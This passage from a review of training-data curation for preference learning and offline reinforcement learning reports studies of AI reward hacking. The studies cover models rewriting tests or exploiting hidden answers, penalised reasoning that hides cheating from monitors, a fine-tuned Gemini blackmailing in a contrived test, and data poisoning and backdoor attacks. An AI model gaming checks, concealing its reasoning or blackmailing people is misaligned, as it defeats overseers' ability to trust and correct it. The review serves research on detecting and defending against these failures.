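In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the label in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The exception was a dataset about code, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to recognise. Djuhera and colleagues treat a disagreement as a sign of a bad label, but the reward model could equally be wrong. Some pairs also contain two nearly identical responses, for which either order is defensible.

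UltraMix, a new mixture, was built from all five datasets using the annotations. The first version kept pairs with a good prompt and a chosen response that scored fairly high and above the rejected one. The next two versions added pairs back.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
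| UltraMix, filtered by quality and reward | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more questions and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The first filter barely helped Llama because it removed too many reasoning problems and ordinary requests for information. The last 3,000 pairs raised both averages even though their prompts had only middling ratings. UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 2.1 and 2.5 points with 30 per cent fewer pairs, and also had the highest average on six other models.

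These 14 benchmarks mostly measure ability. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is the closest to a test of values, and Llama's score on it rose from 56.8 to 63.3. But none of the benchmarks measures whether, for example, a hospital's chatbot has become more considerate towards frightened patients.

### Three answers to difficult pairs

Filtering by reward score removes pairs ranked in the wrong order. Researchers have given conflicting advice about what to do with correctly ranked pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart.

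In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) discard difficult preference pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, trains models on half of the pairs and measures the DPO loss on the other half. It repeats this with new splits until every pair has three scores, then keeps only the pairs with the lowest average loss. To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, the team swapped the labels of the hardest 40 per cent. This didn't help, so they concluded that the pairs were mostly beyond the model's capacity. The test rules out that nearly all the labels were wrong, but if only a third were wrong, swapping every label would have broken twice as many as it fixed.

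Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also favour clear pairs, on the grounds that random errors are more likely to reverse a small margin than a large one. They take one margin from a reward model and another from a small model trained with DPO on a sample of the data, and convert each into a probability that the label is correct. They combine the probabilities p and q as

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

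A pair with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 scores 0.84, while one with 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.69, so strong support from one source doesn't make up for doubt from the other.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, do the opposite and keep the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that DPO learns most from pairs the model can't yet separate. This argument applies only when margins are not negative, since a negative margin suggests a reversed label. But their method ranks margins by signed value, so it first selects the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. For example, a pair with a margin of −3 comes before one with a margin of 0.

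Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the easy pairs and then behaviour cloning on the chosen responses from the difficult ones. The model still learns from a good response, but training no longer pushes it away from a rejected response that may be almost as good. This also avoids making both responses less likely, a problem the team associates with pairs of similar responses.

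All four groups tested their methods on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with labels derived from GPT-4's scores. They also used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges whether a response is better than one from a stronger model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for such judges' preference for long responses.

| Method | What makes a pair difficult | Treatment of difficult pairs | Trained model | Length-controlled win rate, all pairs with DPO → method |
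|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | high loss when held out of training | drop the hardest half | Llama 3, 8 billion | 18.2% → 24.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | small margin from either source | keep the clearest 10% | several | 3 to 8 points higher |
| Qi and colleagues | small or negative margin from another trained model | keep only the hardest 10% | Tulu 3, 8 billion | 18.4% → 18.4% |
| MixDPO | ratings differ by less than 0.5 | imitate the chosen response | Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.4% → 14.4% |

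The evidence for selecting difficult pairs is the weakest. Qi and colleagues raised the uncorrected win rate on UltraFeedback from 16.8 to 19.5 per cent, and their selection beat the full data on the other three datasets they tried. However, a random 10 per cent of the pairs came within 0.9 to 1.3 points of their length-controlled results on all four datasets, and on one it beat the full data. Most of the apparent benefit of selecting difficult pairs may therefore come from redundancy in these datasets.

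With Llama, MixDPO did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, with a win rate of 16.6 per cent against 20.4 per cent. It also works only if few pairs count as difficult. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, which moved about half the pairs to behaviour cloning, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.4 to 3.8 per cent.

### Why the results conflict

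Some of the conflict comes from the judge. Pang and colleagues also tested Selective DPO on Llama 3, using GPT-4.1 as the judge to save money. Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was 8.9 per cent, slightly below their result for plain DPO, whereas Gao and colleagues had reported a lead of almost 7 points over plain DPO. Without the length correction, its win rate in Pang and colleagues' test was nearly twice that of plain DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, so its apparent quality depends on how a judge treats length.

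A larger part comes from the word "margin", which these studies use for different quantities. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, distinguish the explicit margin, which comes from a reward model, from the implicit margin, which comes from the language model's own probabilities. A large explicit margin suggests a clear lesson. A large implicit margin suggests that the model has already learned it. The same pair can therefore rate highly on one measure and poorly on the other, and the team combines them:

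potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

In one pair from the dataset, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7 and rank this mislabelled pair near the top. Subtracting the absolute values instead gives a potential of 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Training on the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest potential gave a length-controlled win rate 2.5 points higher on one model and 6.2 points higher on another than training on a random 40 per cent.

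The absolute values cause a problem when the reward model is right. Suppose the hospital's chatbot strongly favours reassuring patients with chest pain, and the reward model just as strongly favours telling them to call an ambulance. The potential is then about 0, so the filter drops a pair that would be very useful for training the chatbot.

A small implicit margin can also mean different things before and after preference training. Huang and colleagues measure the margin before training, when a small one may only mean that the model hasn't met this kind of comparison yet. Gao and colleagues measure it in models already trained on thousands of other pairs. If the margin is still small or negative, those pairs didn't help with the one being measured, which may be mislabelled, unusual or too hard. It can therefore be sensible both to select pairs with small margins before training and to discard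 pairs whose margins are still small after training on others.

The right cut-off also varies between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs that the model already separates by more than a set margin. A setting that worked for a dataset with widely separated rewards caused repetitive output when a model was trained on more closely matched responses.

### A good pair for one model can harm another

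Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the value of a preference pair depends on the model being trained. They used influence functions to estimate how much training on each pair would improve a model's performance on separate validation pairs, and found that a pair that helped one model could harm another.

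In their main experiment, the team split 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The low-influence pairs made the models worse at ranking new pairs. The high-influence pairs helped at first, but then the models overfitted, becoming very confident about a few kinds of pair while getting worse at many others. The middle third improved the models steadily. The team suggests that the validation labels are themselves subjective, so a pair that matches them extremely well isn't necessarily a good guide to what people want.

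Computing these influences took about 10 hours for a model with only 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined two scores that are faster to compute, which took 5 minutes. One is the implicit margin, and the other is how much training a copy of the model on the validation pairs lowers its loss on a given pair. The combined score selected roughly 70 to 78 per cent of the same pairs as the influences did. Models trained on the selected 50 to 64 per cent of the data had an average win rate 13.58 per cent higher than models trained on all of it.

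Other results suggest that models differ less in which pairs are difficult for them than in how many difficult pairs they can use. Gao and colleagues found that models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned pairs in a similar order, and Deng and colleagues found that the implicit margins of two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, were strongly correlated. But Gao and colleagues also found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 per cent for one with 14 billion. In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model benefited somewhat less from a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than from its own. A hospital that trains a large chatbot should therefore be wary of a dataset filtered for a much smaller one.

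### A small margin between two bad responses

A margin also doesn't measure the quality of either response. If a judge scores responses out of 10, a pair scored 9 and 8.5 has the same margin as a pair scored 2 and 1.5. The first pair can teach a chatbot what separates an excellent response from a good one, while the second mainly gives it two examples of bad responses.

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) plotted the average score of the responses to each prompt against how much the scores varied. They removed the third of prompts with the most variation, then kept the half of the remaining prompts with the highest average scores. To test whether response quality mattered, they compared this selection with a random half of the low-variation prompts. They trained Llama 3 on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO, a variant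 that needs no reference model and corrects for response length.

| Training data | AlpacaEval win rate, DPO | AlpacaEval win rate, SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Low variation, random half | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Low variation, high quality | 17.7% | 25.2% |

With SimPO, the quality check nearly tripled the win rate. With DPO, it recovered most of the performance lost by training on less data, but training on the full dataset was still slightly better. On another, smaller dataset with human labels, the quality check made little difference with either method. How much quality matters therefore depends on the training method and the data.

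The same scores can reveal bad labels. One prompt asked who sings a particular song in a film and requested a short answer. GPT-4 gave 2.75 to the only response that contained just the correct name, LaVern Baker, and 3.25 to a response that named Cher and then answered an unrelated question. The score used by Lee and colleagues, which measures similarity to a reference answer written by GPT-4o, was far higher for the correct response. This method works well for questions with one right answer, but for a question about how to break bad news, it would favor responses that resemble GPT-4o's.

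### Filters that import a judge's values

Suppose a hospital is training a chatbot and asks raters to compare 1,000 pairs of responses about a serious diagnosis, each with one blunt response and one gentle one. The raters choose the blunt response in 600 pairs. The hospital then drops every pair in which a reward model scores the rejected response higher. If the reward model always scores gentle responses higher, only the 400 pairs in which the raters chose the gentle response remain. A chatbot trained on those pairs learns to favour gentle responses, even though the raters chose blunt ones more often.

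Agreement between the labels and the reward model also rises from 40 to 100 per cent after filtering, but this is not evidence that the data has improved. Filtering with a reward model or a language-model judge removes exactly the pairs on which people disagree with it, so the remaining labels must agree with it. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead of dropping them would be worse, because it would leave 1,000 pairs favouring gentleness.

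GPT-4 supplied the scores behind UltraFeedback's labels, and language models also judge the responses in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A filter that shifts the data towards preferences these models share can raise the win rate on these benchmarks without making the responses any better for people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on automatic evaluators may introduce biases, and recommend adding human judgements.

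*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested its filters by asking people about samples of the pairs each filter had kept or swapped. When the filter was one ordinary reward model, people agreed with 69 per cent of the labels it kept but only 57 per cent of those it swapped, little better than chance. When the filter combined two reward models, they agreed with 86 per cent of the kept labels and 92 per cent of the swapped ones. A good filter can therefore correct many mistakes, but even with 92 per cent agreement overall, most of the swaps could be wrong for a particular topic or group of people.

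Filtering by human consensus has a similar effect. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15 per cent of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, couldn't agree. Like Yuan and colleagues' filter for crowd workers, this filter can discard differences in values along with mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that how curators combine conflicting labels determines which views the model can learn from. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends recruiting raters who reflect the population the system will serve and storing each rater's label separately, so that later training can still use their disagreements.

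Some disagreements aren't worth keeping, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters sometimes have no preference and pick an answer only because they have to. The hospital could ask some raters the same question again a few weeks later. If raters who disagreed give the same answers again, their disagreement is probably real.

Before deleting anything, the hospital should have people judge a random sample of the pairs its filter flags for removal, without seeing the scores or the original labels. It should also count the flagged pairs by topic and rater group, and a value audit could show whether those pairs have something in common. The hospital can delete factual errors like the one about the song. If most of the flagged pairs are about how to talk to dying patients, it should keep them and ask its patients and staff what the chatbot should say.

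## Why filtered data can still teach unwanted behaviour

Suppose the hospital keeps only the runs that its robot logged as on-time deliveries. In a few of them, the robot marked the delivery as complete while still outside the ward. These runs pass the filter because it relies on the robot's incorrect log entry. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measured reward without doing what was intended. Experiments with language models show that even a few such examples can matter a great deal, and that a filter can judge every outcome correctly and still leave data that teaches cheating.

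### Transcripts that passed the tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a language model can pass the test without solving the problem, and both are easy to check. The model gets several numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by combining the numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. It can edit two files, one for its answer and one with the test that checks the answer, so it can also pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept anything. A transcript counts as cheating if it passes the test without solving the original problem.

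The team collected about 16,000 transcripts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. It cheated in about 1.2 per cent of the kept transcripts, or roughly 190. The team then trained other models to imitate the kept transcripts (behaviour cloning). Afterwards, it trained those models on new problems with online reinforcement learning, where the reward came mostly from passing the test.

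Without the transcripts, only two of eight models learned to cheat during the practice stage. Imitating the transcripts first caused several of the others to learn it too. They almost never cheated right after imitation, but most learned to within 100 steps of practice, and one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually cheated on 96 per cent of problems. A developer who tested that model at the end of the offline stage would have seen almost no cheating.

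The Qwen model also seems to have learned a particular way of cheating from the transcripts. It nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without transcripts always changed the target instead.

Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20 per cent of the time. To test whether small models had been trained on too few cheating transcripts, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of exactly 2,000 transcripts and replaced honest ones with cheating ones. The table shows roughly how often each model cheated by the end of its practice.

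| Model (3 billion parameters) | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 40% | 45–52% |

At 5 per cent, the dataset has only 100 cheats, fewer than the original one. Yet Llama 3.2, which had stayed below 20 per cent after training on the original data, now reached 80. For these small models, the share of cheats seems to matter more than the number. Souly and others had reported the opposite in 2025, that a roughly fixed number of planted examples is enough however large the dataset is. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their models differ because they are much smaller. (The 20 per cent dataset needs 400 cheats, about twice as many as the filtered transcripts contained, so it must have included repeats or extra ones.)

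When the team deleted every cheating transcript before imitation and repeated the same practice, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the problems honestly, the best result of any condition. Penalising cheating during practice also kept it below 20 per cent and let honest performance recover. Strict warnings in the prompt stopped the cheating too, but the model then solved no problems.

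Deleting the cheats requires a true check on every transcript, but only once, because the dataset is fixed. The check is worth doing because cheating can spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the share of the Qwen model's passing solutions that a judge marked as cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. In the hospital, the true check might be a nurse's scan when the medicine arrives, which the robot can't produce by itself.

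Countdown-Code is an easy case because every cheat visibly changes a file. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover cheating spread over a long interaction or hidden in a model's reasoning.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

In another experiment, cheating rose even though the filter judged every outcome correctly. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception for the wrong one. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant adding such exceptions, and the model cheated 28 per cent of the time.

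The researchers gave a model a prompt that encouraged cheating, sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked them by hand. They then trained the same model on these 146 solutions, including the reasoning that led to them, but without the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. When the researchers left the prompt in during training, cheating fell.

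The reasoning in the kept transcripts probably teaches the behaviour. The model mentions the test cases in half of these transcripts, states an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and points out that one of them is wrong in 20 per cent. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expects 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model spots the error, considers writing a workaround, and then writes the correct program. Considering a workaround was a response to an instruction in the original prompt, so training on the transcript without that prompt teaches the model to consider workarounds when nobody has mentioned them.

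The same transcripts also increased cheating in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. Perhaps those two models had more to learn from the honest endings than from the reasoning about workarounds. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in.

The researchers tested only this kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. One critic suspected that the filter had missed some cheats. The language model that did the first screening had missed two or three, which the researchers found and removed by hand. The multiple-choice version needed no judge because each option was known to be honest or not. Another critic objected to a comparison in which training on honest transcripts without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating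 as training only on cheating transcripts with the prompt. The objection is fair, since a model trained on cheats with the prompt may learn to cheat only when told to. The most useful test still to be run is training on the answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that screening during reinforcement learning also failed in some runs, although the monitors they used to drop suspicious outputs made mistakes.

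A hospital could easily repeat this by accident. Suppose it prompts a chatbot to keep patients satisfied above all else, saves only the honest replies and their reasoning, and trains a new chatbot on them without the prompt. If the first chatbot often considered in its reasoning whether to tell patients what they want to hear, the new one may learn to consider this by default. The hospital should store the original prompt with every record and, where possible, generate the data under the prompt it plans to use.

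### When removing the examples changes nothing

Both experiments began with a known kind of cheating, but developers more often notice a bad habit in a finished model and then look for the training examples that caused it. Imitation data is a sensible place to look. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant traits to general pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (behaviour cloning on example responses) rather than to reinforcement learning.

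But deleting suspicious examples often does very little to prevent unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by different models. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model tended to doubt that the year was 2026, and it blackmailed people in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the answers came from models outside the Gemini family.

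About 7 per cent of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts hardly changed the confusion about dates, but keeping them and replacing only Gemini's answers eliminated it. The same was true of blackmail when the team dropped the 5 per cent of prompts that led to role play, or kept them and replaced the answers.

Deletion leaves the model with no examples of what to do when a date comes up, so it generalises from the remaining answers. The team thinks those answers may still contain milder versions of the trait, but doesn't know which features carry them. A replacement gives the model something else to imitate, so a curator who finds a bad answer should consider writing a good one for the same prompt before deleting the record.

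Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found similar results with OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They then scored every example for how much it probably contributed to each habit, removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 per cent, and trained again. For most of the habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like the phrase about valid feelings, but removing the top 10 per cent didn't make the model use it any less.

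Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned a whole assistant character and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. If so, the habits don't come from any small group of examples. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Coding data didn't bring it out, and filtering did reduce it.

The filters worked in a control experiment where the cause was known. The training data combined 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7 per cent of the time. When a language-model judge removed half the data, including 97 per cent of the reckless examples, the rate fell to zero. Removing half at random lowered it only to 13.9 per cent. Filtering can therefore remove a behaviour that comes from a distinct set of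 records. All these tests used a small-scale form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, so they may not predict the results of a full training run.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and others introduced in 2025. One model, the teacher, is given a prompt saying that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, and a second model, the student, trains on the numbers. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats as well, even answering questions with cat puns, although a curator who read every training record would find only numbers.

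The trait affects which numbers the teacher picks. A teacher that loves cats and one that loves owls would write different numbers in only a few places. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and others that training on those places alone still passes on the trait, while leaving them out weakens it. The study also measured how concentrated the signal is by comparing each token's probability under a prompt with the trait and under neutral prompts. In about 7,300 sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for 67 per cent of the total difference on average. For a teacher prompted towards malicious responses, the figure was 71 per cent.

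A filter could in principle remove the tokens that carry the signal. But to find them, the curator has to compare prompts with and without the trait, and so has to know which trait to look for.

The effect appears reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. Researchers usually say it requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This claim is hard to check for the OpenAI models because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

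A hospital can reduce the risk of subliminal learning by generating its data with a model from a different family than the one it is training. The trained model can still copy habits that are visible in the data. The traits that Google DeepMind studied passed between models with different starting weights, which the team counts as evidence against subliminal learning in that case. The transcripts from GPT-4o-mini also changed other models, so subliminal learning can't fully explain that result either. All of these experiments used language models, so they don't show whether a robot's driving logs can carry hidden traits in the same way.

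### Filters that look inside the model

When a record's text looks innocent, a filter can examine how the model processes it. QoQ and CUPID do this with gradients to choose robot demonstrations. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find cheating that doesn't show in the model's written reasoning. In one task, the prompt for each maths problem contains the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The model learns to use this answer while writing a plausible derivation.

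Their method, GRIFT, has four steps:

1. It calculates how training on each transcript would change a small set of parameters added to five of the model's layers, and compresses the result into a short vector, or fingerprint.
2. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters.
3. An inspector reads the 16 most typical transcripts from each cluster and decides which cluster contains the cheats. In the experiments, a strong language model played this role.
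4. Every transcript gets a score from its squared distances to the centre of the cheating cluster, d_c, and of the honest cluster, d_h:

cheating score = exp(−d_c) / (exp(−d_c) + exp(−d_h))

A transcript with d_c = 0.2 and d_h = 1 scores 0.69, so it is more likely to be a cheat than not.

To check the results, Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one. A model that had solved the problem itself would still give the correct answer. Of the maths transcripts that GRIFT kept, 88 per cent passed this test, compared with 71 per cent for a rival method, TRACE. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at different points and checks whether the model can already give the rewarded answer. The team then trained a partly corrupted model on the transcripts that each method kept. The table shows how many test problems the model solved honestly.

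| Training | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden answers at any stage | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Hidden answers, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Partly corrupted model, before filtering | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then trained on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then trained on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then trained on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |

GRIFT helped on both tasks, but it recovered well under half of the gap between the corrupted model and one that never saw hidden answers. On the code problems, the other two selections made the model worse than no further training did. Of GRIFT's maths transcripts, 12 per cent failed the test, which is ten times the share of cheats in Countdown-Code's data. The tasks are different, but a hospital shouldn't assume that such a dataset is safe for later reinforcement learning.

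GRIFT needs access to the model's weights and a gradient calculation for every transcript. Restricting it to five layers made it 3.6 times faster than using all the parameters, and more accurate. It became less reliable when over 90 per cent of the transcripts were cheats, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. It might have the same problem when only 1 per cent are cheats, which a careful curator is more likely to face.

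When the prompt is easy to change, the curator can use the check as a filter. For example, the hospital could ask its chatbot the same medical question twice, once with the patient suggesting the right diagnosis and once with the patient suggesting a wrong one, and keep the replies only if both are correct.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a method for preference pairs that takes less compute. OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests before direct preference optimization but complied afterwards if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The company's researchers subtracted the model's internal activations for the refusals from those for the harmful replies. They then looked for training pairs in which the activations for the chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied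 with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs cut harmful replies by 63 per cent. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful replies by 78 per cent, but slightly reduced mathematical ability. This again suggests that correcting bad examples works better than deleting them. The responses came from twenty language models, and removing the data from the worst four cut harmful replies by 84 per cent.

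Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge, though both alternatives did better when the team removed only a few pairs. The $30 doesn't include the work of discovering the problem, and Goodfire needed 150 prompts on which the model had already gone wrong. The method can therefore trace a known fault, but it won't by itself guarantee that a dataset has no others.

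### Penalising what a model writes

Reasoning about cheating may teach a model to cheat, but a Google experiment suggests that penalising any mention of it can hide the behaviour without removing it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating increased by 26 per cent. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

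A model can't adapt to a filter applied to transcripts it has already written, but the filter can still leave unwanted behaviour in the dataset. If 1,000 transcripts contain cheating and 112 of those don't mention it, deleting every transcript that mentions cheating removes 888 and leaves the 112 that nobody can find by reading. If the hospital then trains a model on the remaining data, collects new transcripts from it and filters them in the same way, each round favours models that cheat without mentioning it.

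The hospital can use suspicious reasoning as evidence of where the problem started. If many transcripts contain reasoning about how to fool a test, it should fix the test or change the prompt, then regenerate the data. It should also keep at least one check that it never uses to select records, so it can still tell whether the cheating has stopped.

### Deliberate contamination

An outsider can also plant harmful records on purpose, which is called *data poisoning*. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that developers often train on openly shared data that anyone can contribute to. In the attack it studies, a malicious contributor alters a small part of the dataset so that the trained policy earns low rewards or even penalties. The contributor needs no expertise in robotics or driving.

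Other attacks are designed to stay hidden for longer. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work on backdoors in offline datasets, which make a policy behave normally until it meets a trigger. It also finds that a limited amount of tampering does more damage when concentrated on a few influential records. A dataset's average quality is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with it.

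No share of bad records is known to be small enough to ignore. The few examples of cheating in Countdown-Code corrupted several models, even though no attacker had planted them.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes two common defences. De-Pois trains a model on data known to be clean and uses it to identify records that don't fit, so it requires a trusted dataset. TRIM estimates which records deviate most from the rest and removes a fraction of them. It could remove rare but good behaviour, such as the only run in which the robot waits for a patient with a walking frame. The hospital should also record who supplied each run and keep an unaltered copy of the log, so that it can remove everything from one source if that source is found to be compromised.

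A *certified defence* mathematically guarantees a limit on how much a policy's actions or performance could change under any attack, known or unknown, that makes up to a set number of changes to the training data. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. An attacker who interferes with data collection can add, delete or alter up to r whole trajectories, while one who reaches the data afterwards can modify individual records within them.

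Voting is one way to get such a guarantee. Suppose the hospital uses a fixed rule to divide its log into 50 parts and trains a separate policy on each. At a blind corner, 40 policies vote to slow down and 10 don't, so the robot follows the majority and slows down. A planted trajectory ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 14 planted trajectories each changed a vote, the majority would still be 26 to 24 for slowing down. The action at that corner is therefore certified against any 14 added trajectories.

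The drawback is that each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the log and may have no examples of rare situations. The certificate is also only relative to what the robot would have learned from the untouched log. If the hospital's own records teach the robot to squeeze past patients, a certified policy will do the same.

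## Checking the trained policy before it acts

Even with careful curation and a defence against tampering, a hospital can't be sure how the trained robot will behave on the ward. Researchers usually find out by running the policy. Liu and colleagues, for example, train every method offline but score it by running it in simulators on their 38 tasks. A hospital with no trustworthy simulator of its patients has to judge the policy from recorded data until it lets the robot move.

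Checking the policy before it acts is hard because it behaves differently from the porters, so it will reach situations that aren't in the log. The labels are also a problem, because the hospital often judges the policy by the same ones that trained it. If the robot logged some deliveries as complete while it was still outside the ward, a policy that learned to do the same will score well in any evaluation that uses those entries.

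### Reweighting the old runs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy recorded. One of the oldest methods, importance weighting, averages the recorded returns but counts a run more if the new policy would be more likely to produce it. The weight of a run is

(π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)) · (π(a₂ | s₂) / π_b(a₂ | s₂)) · …

where π is the new policy and π_b is the behaviour policy.

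Reweighting the logged runs works well for a single decision. Suppose the logs took the careful route 20 per cent of the time and the new policy takes it 90 per cent. Each careful run gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each fast run gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Of 1,000 logged runs, the 200 careful ones then have a total weight of 900 and the 800 fast ones have 100, which matches the new policy's 90/10 split.

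Over ten such decisions, a run with ten careful choices gets a weight of 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. The new policy would produce such a run 35 per cent of the time, but only about one in 10 million logged runs is like this. A typical logged run, with two careful choices out of ten, has a weight of about one millionth. If every run had a return of 1, the correct estimate would be 1, but the estimate from a log of 10,000 runs would be below 0.5 about four times in five and above 9 about once in 25.

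This problem is called the *curse of horizon*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives an error bound proportional to √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest ratio for a single decision, H is the number of decisions and n is the number of runs. The bound is useful when the new policy stays close to the old one. For example, if C is 1.1, ten decisions multiply the weight by at most 2.6.

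Refinements reduce the variance but don't eliminate it. One multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, and another, the doubly robust estimator, combines the weights with estimated values. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested both on simulated robots with runs of up to 1,000 steps. The estimates were still unreliable, even though the policy being evaluated had produced 90 per cent of the recorded actions. Weighting whole sub-tasks, such as taking the lift, leaves fewer ratios to multiply, but the variance still depends on the length of the run, according to *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026).

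Treating a chatbot's whole response as one action doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5 per cent more likely, the response gets a weight of about 130.

Importance weighting also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which the hospital would have to estimate for its mixture of porters and software. The behaviour policy must also have some chance of taking any action that the new policy might take. If the log contains no fast turns at blind corners, the average omits the new policy's fast turns there and the collisions they cause. The hospital can at least check for this by measuring how much probability the new policy gives to unrecorded actions in the recorded states.

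### Fitted values and learned models

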